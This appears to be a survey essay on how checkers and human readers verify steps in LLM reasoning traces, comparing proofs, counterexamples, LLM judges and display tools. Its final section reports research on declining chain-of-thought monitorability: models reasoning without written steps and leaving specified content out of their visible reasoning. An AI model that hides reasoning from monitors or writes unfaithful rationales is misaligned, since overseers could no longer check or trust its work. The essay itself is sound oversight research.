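A detection rate summarizes a checker's verdicts on many steps, but someone reading a trace has to decide whether to believe the verdict on a single step. That decision depends partly on the evidence given with the verdict.

### One step, six kinds of evidence

Suppose that a text has four sentences:

1. Every volunteer has a badge.
2. Ines has a badge.
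3. Nobody on the payroll is a volunteer.
4. Ines is on the payroll.

A trace cites the first two and concludes that Ines is a volunteer. The step reverses the rule about badges, so it is invalid, and its conclusion also contradicts sentences 3 and 4. Here is what different methods might return:

| Evidence | Verdict | What the reader sees | What the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof tree (VANESSA with an entailment model) | Valid | "Ines has a badge" is a premise. It entails "Ines is a volunteer". Therefore Ines is a volunteer. | The splitting of the sentences |
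| Counterexample (Z3) | Invalid | Ines has a badge and is not a volunteer | The formulas |
| Minimal set of conflicting statements (Z3) | Contradiction | "Ines is a volunteer", sentence 3, sentence 4 | The formulas |
| Premises to accept (VeriCoT) | Valid, given the premise | "Everyone who has a badge is a volunteer" | The formulas |
| Written critique (LLM judge) | Invalid | "Volunteers have badges, but other people may have them too." | That the judge overlooked nothing else |
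| Bare score (process reward model) | 0.12 | Nothing further | Everything |

Two of these methods approve the step, because a proof tree or a list of premises normally supports an approval. Both show the faulty link, so a careful reader can reject the approval.

A reader can easily check the counterexample by putting its values into sentences 1 and 2. The conflicting set is minimal, since any two of its statements can be true together. The set shows that the conclusion contradicts the text, but none of its statements mentions badges, so it does not show where the reasoning went wrong.

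For a step this short, the critique is as easy to check as the counterexample. But a critique may not match its verdict. Some judges in Ghafouri's test described a contradiction and still called the run safe. A counterexample can't conflict with a verdict of "invalid" in this way, because its existence makes the step invalid for the given formulas.

Even solvers give some verdicts without evidence. A rejection from VANESSA means only that it found no proof of the step. When Z3 confirms that a step is valid, it outputs only "unsat" by default. An LLM judge that approves a step also often gives the reader nothing to examine beyond "no error found".

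### Does one black box add trust in another?

Sadeddine and Suchanek found that language models judge reasoning steps fairly well. They still argue that verification needs transparent methods, because one black-box model's approval of another's output can raise trust in the reasoning only marginally. The reader can see neither why the first model wrote a step nor why the second accepted it.

How much an approval adds can be calculated:

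odds that a step is valid after approval = odds before × (share of valid steps approved / share of invalid steps approved)

In the FOLIO traces by Llama 3, 67% of the steps are valid, or odds of about 2 to 1. The smaller Llama 3 8B, judging whole steps, approved 89% of the valid steps and about 62% of the invalid ones, so it was about 1.4 times as likely to approve a valid step as an invalid one. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 raises the chance that an approved step is valid from 67% to 74%, so "marginally" is a fair description.

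On ProofWriter steps with inserted negations, however, the same judge approved 88% of the valid steps and only about 5% of the invalid ones. Its approval there raises the chance that a step is valid from 53% to 95%, although the judge is just as opaque. This supports one reply to the argument, that measured reliability can justify trust without a visible proof. People rely on thermometers and blood tests without knowing how they work. On FOLIO, a judge that approved 90% of valid steps and 2% of invalid ones would raise the chance from 67% to about 99%.

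The weakness of this reply is that the ratio may be different for the text at hand. The table shows the share of valid steps before any check and among the steps that each method approved, from Sadeddine and Suchanek's figures:

| Steps | Before checking | Llama 3 8B, whole step | VANESSA with Llama 3 | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, negations | 53% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| ProntoQA, traces by Llama 3 | 70% | 74% | 97% | 96% |
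| FOLIO, traces by Llama 3 | 67% | 74% | 81% | 87% |
| EntailmentBank, negations | 47% | 67% | 76% | 76% |
| EntailmentBank, irrelevant sentences | 52% | 60% | 65% | 86% |

Testing the judge only on ProofWriter would lead someone to trust it far too much on FOLIO. Newer scorers have the same problem. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score fell by more than half between ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify*. The two methods with a solver also become less reliable as the text becomes more varied, so even a method with a solver needs to be tested on the kind of text it will check.

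A visible proof lets readers check an individual verdict, if they are able and willing to, even when nobody has tested the method on similar text. If nobody reads the proofs, the only reason to trust VANESSA when it marks an EntailmentBank step as valid is its measured reliability.

### Proofs from formulas that a model wrote

There is a fairly good case that VANESSA is transparent. Sadeddine and Suchanek write that its proofs show the source of each premise and every deduction. They say the only black box left is the judgment of whether one short sentence entails another, though they do not count the neural models that replace pronouns and parse the sentences. Anyone who reads English can judge a link such as the one in the Zelda proof between selling 1m units and selling 1m copies.

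A reader can still make the same mistake as the model. In the false proof about Djokovic, the link from "Djokovic is an athlete" to "Djokovic is a professional tennis player" is visible, but a tennis fan may accept it because they know the second sentence is true.

When a language model translates whole sentences, the reader has more to check and needs to know the notation. If the model reverses the rule that volunteers have badges and writes hasBadge(x) → volunteer(x), a solver correctly proves that Ines is a volunteer. The reader can inspect every line of the proof, but the error is in the translation. The symbol names may make it harder to notice, because both belong in the formula and only the arrow is wrong. A missing formula is even harder to spot, because the reader has to go back to the text to find what the model left out.

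A reader can therefore check such a proof only from the formulas onwards, and has to judge whether the formulas match the text. *VeriCoT* helps with part of that judgement by stating its premises in plain language.

Guo and colleagues designed LeanSide around the same problem. They argue that users can trust a verdict only after confirming that the system formalized what they meant. LeanSide displays a plain-language version of the Lean code next to each step of a student's proof, and it highlights ambiguous references along with the meaning it assigned to them. The student doesn't have to read Lean, but the plain-language version is also a translation and can be wrong. If it read "every volunteer has a badge" when the code meant "everyone with a badge is a volunteer", the student would confirm a formula that nobody had checked.

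LeanSide marks verified claims green, and it also marks every assumption green because students may assume what they like. That makes sense for a student setting up a proof, but a tool for checking traces that did the same would mark an invented premise green.

### ReasonDiag: a display for long traces

*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, an interactive tool that combines automatic checks with a visual display. Its designers first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who complained about long traces, abrupt jumps and having to search the web themselves to verify claims.

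The checker works in four stages:

1. A program splits the trace into sentences. GPT-5 labels the role of each one, such as planning or calculating, and sets aside sentences that make no checkable claim.
2. GPT-5 links each remaining sentence to the earlier ones it depends on, using PARC's method.
3. A fact-checking tool searches the web for evidence about each claim. It flags a claim not only when the sources refute it but also when they conflict or when it finds none.
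4. GPT-5 translates the sentence and its premises into formulas and then into code for Z3.

The display has three parts. The first is an overview that shows each step as a circle on a horizontal line. Errors are red, and red arcs lead from them to the later steps that depend on them. The second part groups the steps into sections with short summaries and draws lines from premises to conclusions. The third contains the original text.

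Clicking on a step flagged as faulty opens a window that gives the reason. The window lists the evidence for and against the claim if the error is factual, and the step's premises if it is logical. The published description doesn't mention the formulas or a counterexample, so the user can see which sentences to compare but apparently not what Z3 found.

It is also unclear which test Z3 runs. According to the researchers, an unstated assumption makes the formulas unsatisfiable. In the refutation test, it would make them satisfiable, because it allows a counterexample. If Z3 instead tests the premises together with the conclusion, an unstated assumption causes no conflict and the step passes.

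To evaluate the checker, ten annotators labelled 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 long traces. These are averages over the traces, with errors as the positive class:

| Method | Faulty sentences flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-5 with a yes-or-no prompt | 66% | 43% |

In four of the 13 traces, more than 90% of ReasonDiag's flags were wrong. The researchers accept this because users can check a false flag quickly but have to search the whole trace to find a missed error. The arcs also help users follow a run of inherited false flags back to its source.

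Sixteen people recruited at a university then used the tool in sessions of about 50 minutes. A mathematics undergraduate examined a 97-step trace. She started from the final answer, which the display marked as depending on an error, and followed the red links back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. A doctoral student in machine learning followed an answer about baseball back to a number that the model had recalled with the words "I'm not sure". Later steps used the number as fact, although the trace contained no new evidence for it.

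Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps but found it harder to explain the errors. When the window displayed a source that contradicted a claim, they saw the problem immediately, but for subtle logical errors they had to reconstruct the argument themselves. Some wanted the tool to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence, much as VeriCoT separates "ungrounded" from "contradiction".

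The ReasonDiag paper concludes that the system helps users more than plain text does. Its user study cannot establish this, because it had no comparison group and collected ratings and comments rather than counting the errors that people found.

### Do people find more errors with better evidence?

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on the layout of traces in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They randomly assigned 125 people to one of four displays of worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Each person reviewed ten solutions and had to identify the wrong step in the faulty ones.

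| Display | Errors detected | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Graph of values and operations | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph beat plain text by 12 points, but the graph and the other two interactive displays also had a problem summary and colours for the variables. The graph's lead over the interactive text, which is a fairer comparison, is 5 points. The solutions came from a pool of 450 faulty and 50 correct ones, so the experiment gives little information about false alarms. It also did not test formal evidence, since no display included a proof, a counterexample or a checker's verdict.

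Critiques may even discourage people from looking at other evidence. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied people who judged claims with the help of an AI fact-checker and could open the underlying sources. They relied on the sources in every condition, but used them less often when the system also gave a plain-language explanation. They returned to the sources when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, so a wrong but convincing explanation would not prompt them to check. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which fluent explanations made wrong conclusions particularly hard to reject.

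No study appears to have given two groups of people the same faulty steps, one group with counterexamples and the other with critiques. Such a study should include wrong verdicts, because the main purpose of showing evidence is to let people overrule the checker when it is mistaken.

### Sound and faithful

A trace is faithful if it shows how the model reached its answer. Suppose the text about badges also states that Omar is a volunteer and wears a lanyard, and the question is whether he has a badge. If a model answers "yes" because of the lanyard but writes that every volunteer has a badge and Omar is a volunteer, its trace is sound but unfaithful. A trace can also be faithful but unsound, for example if the model concluded that Ines is a volunteer by reversing the rule and the trace shows that step.

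The step checkers discussed so far cannot distinguish these cases. A solver given the same formulas returns the same verdict whether a model, a student or a random generator wrote the step.

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, try to check both properties for questions that come with a text. Their method turns the facts in the text and each step of the trace into simple logical statements. It then uses counterfactual attribution to estimate which facts the model relied on when it wrote each step. The general idea of such attribution is to change or remove a fact and measure the effect on the model's output. Finally, a solver and an LLM judge check each step, which receives three scores:

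- Groundedness measures whether the full text supports the step.
- Validity measures whether the facts that the model relied on support the step.
- Utility measures whether the step helps to reach the final answer.

Groundedness and validity have different meanings here than in the rest of the discussion. Each score measures a step's support from a different set of facts. Removing the lanyard might make the model much less likely to write "Omar has a badge", while removing the fact that he is a volunteer might change little. The step would then score high on groundedness and low on validity, which is a sign that the model did not reach it through the argument it wrote.

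On three sets of questions, the method outperformed other ways of testing faithfulness, including one that perturbs the trace. Pramanik and colleagues combine the three scores into a single faithfulness score, so a low total could also mean that a step was faithful but useless. Attribution can miss information that the model relied on. If two sentences contain the same information, removing either one may change nothing. And the model may rely on something it learned in training, which isn't in the text to remove.

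The word "faithful" often has other meanings in this field. In the test of SymDiag, it meant something close to soundness. Bansal and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "unfaithful" if it contains hallucinated steps or contradictions, but in the same discussion they cite research on whether traces reflect the model's real decision process. In work on proof assistants, a faithful translation is one that preserves the meaning of the original. A high "faithfulness" score may therefore be no evidence of how a model reached its answer.

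### Reasoning that is not on the page

A checker can examine only the text it receives, which may not be the model's own trace. *When the Chain Breaks* reports that, as of March 2026, the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning itself. A summary can leave out a faulty step or create a gap that the original did not have.

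Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than expected.

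One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate on a broader set of tasks, gives a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

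These figures measure what a model can do when it must answer without written steps, so they do not show how much reasoning it leaves out in ordinary use. But the amount it could leave out is growing, and OpenAI's researchers expect this to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they found that models reason better without written steps as their underlying ability to predict text improves.

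Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. A step checker might not detect such an omission, because the remaining steps can all be sound.

If the omission leaves a gap, a strong prover may be able to fill it. The resulting proof would settle whether the answer is right, but it would contain the prover's reasoning rather than the model's.
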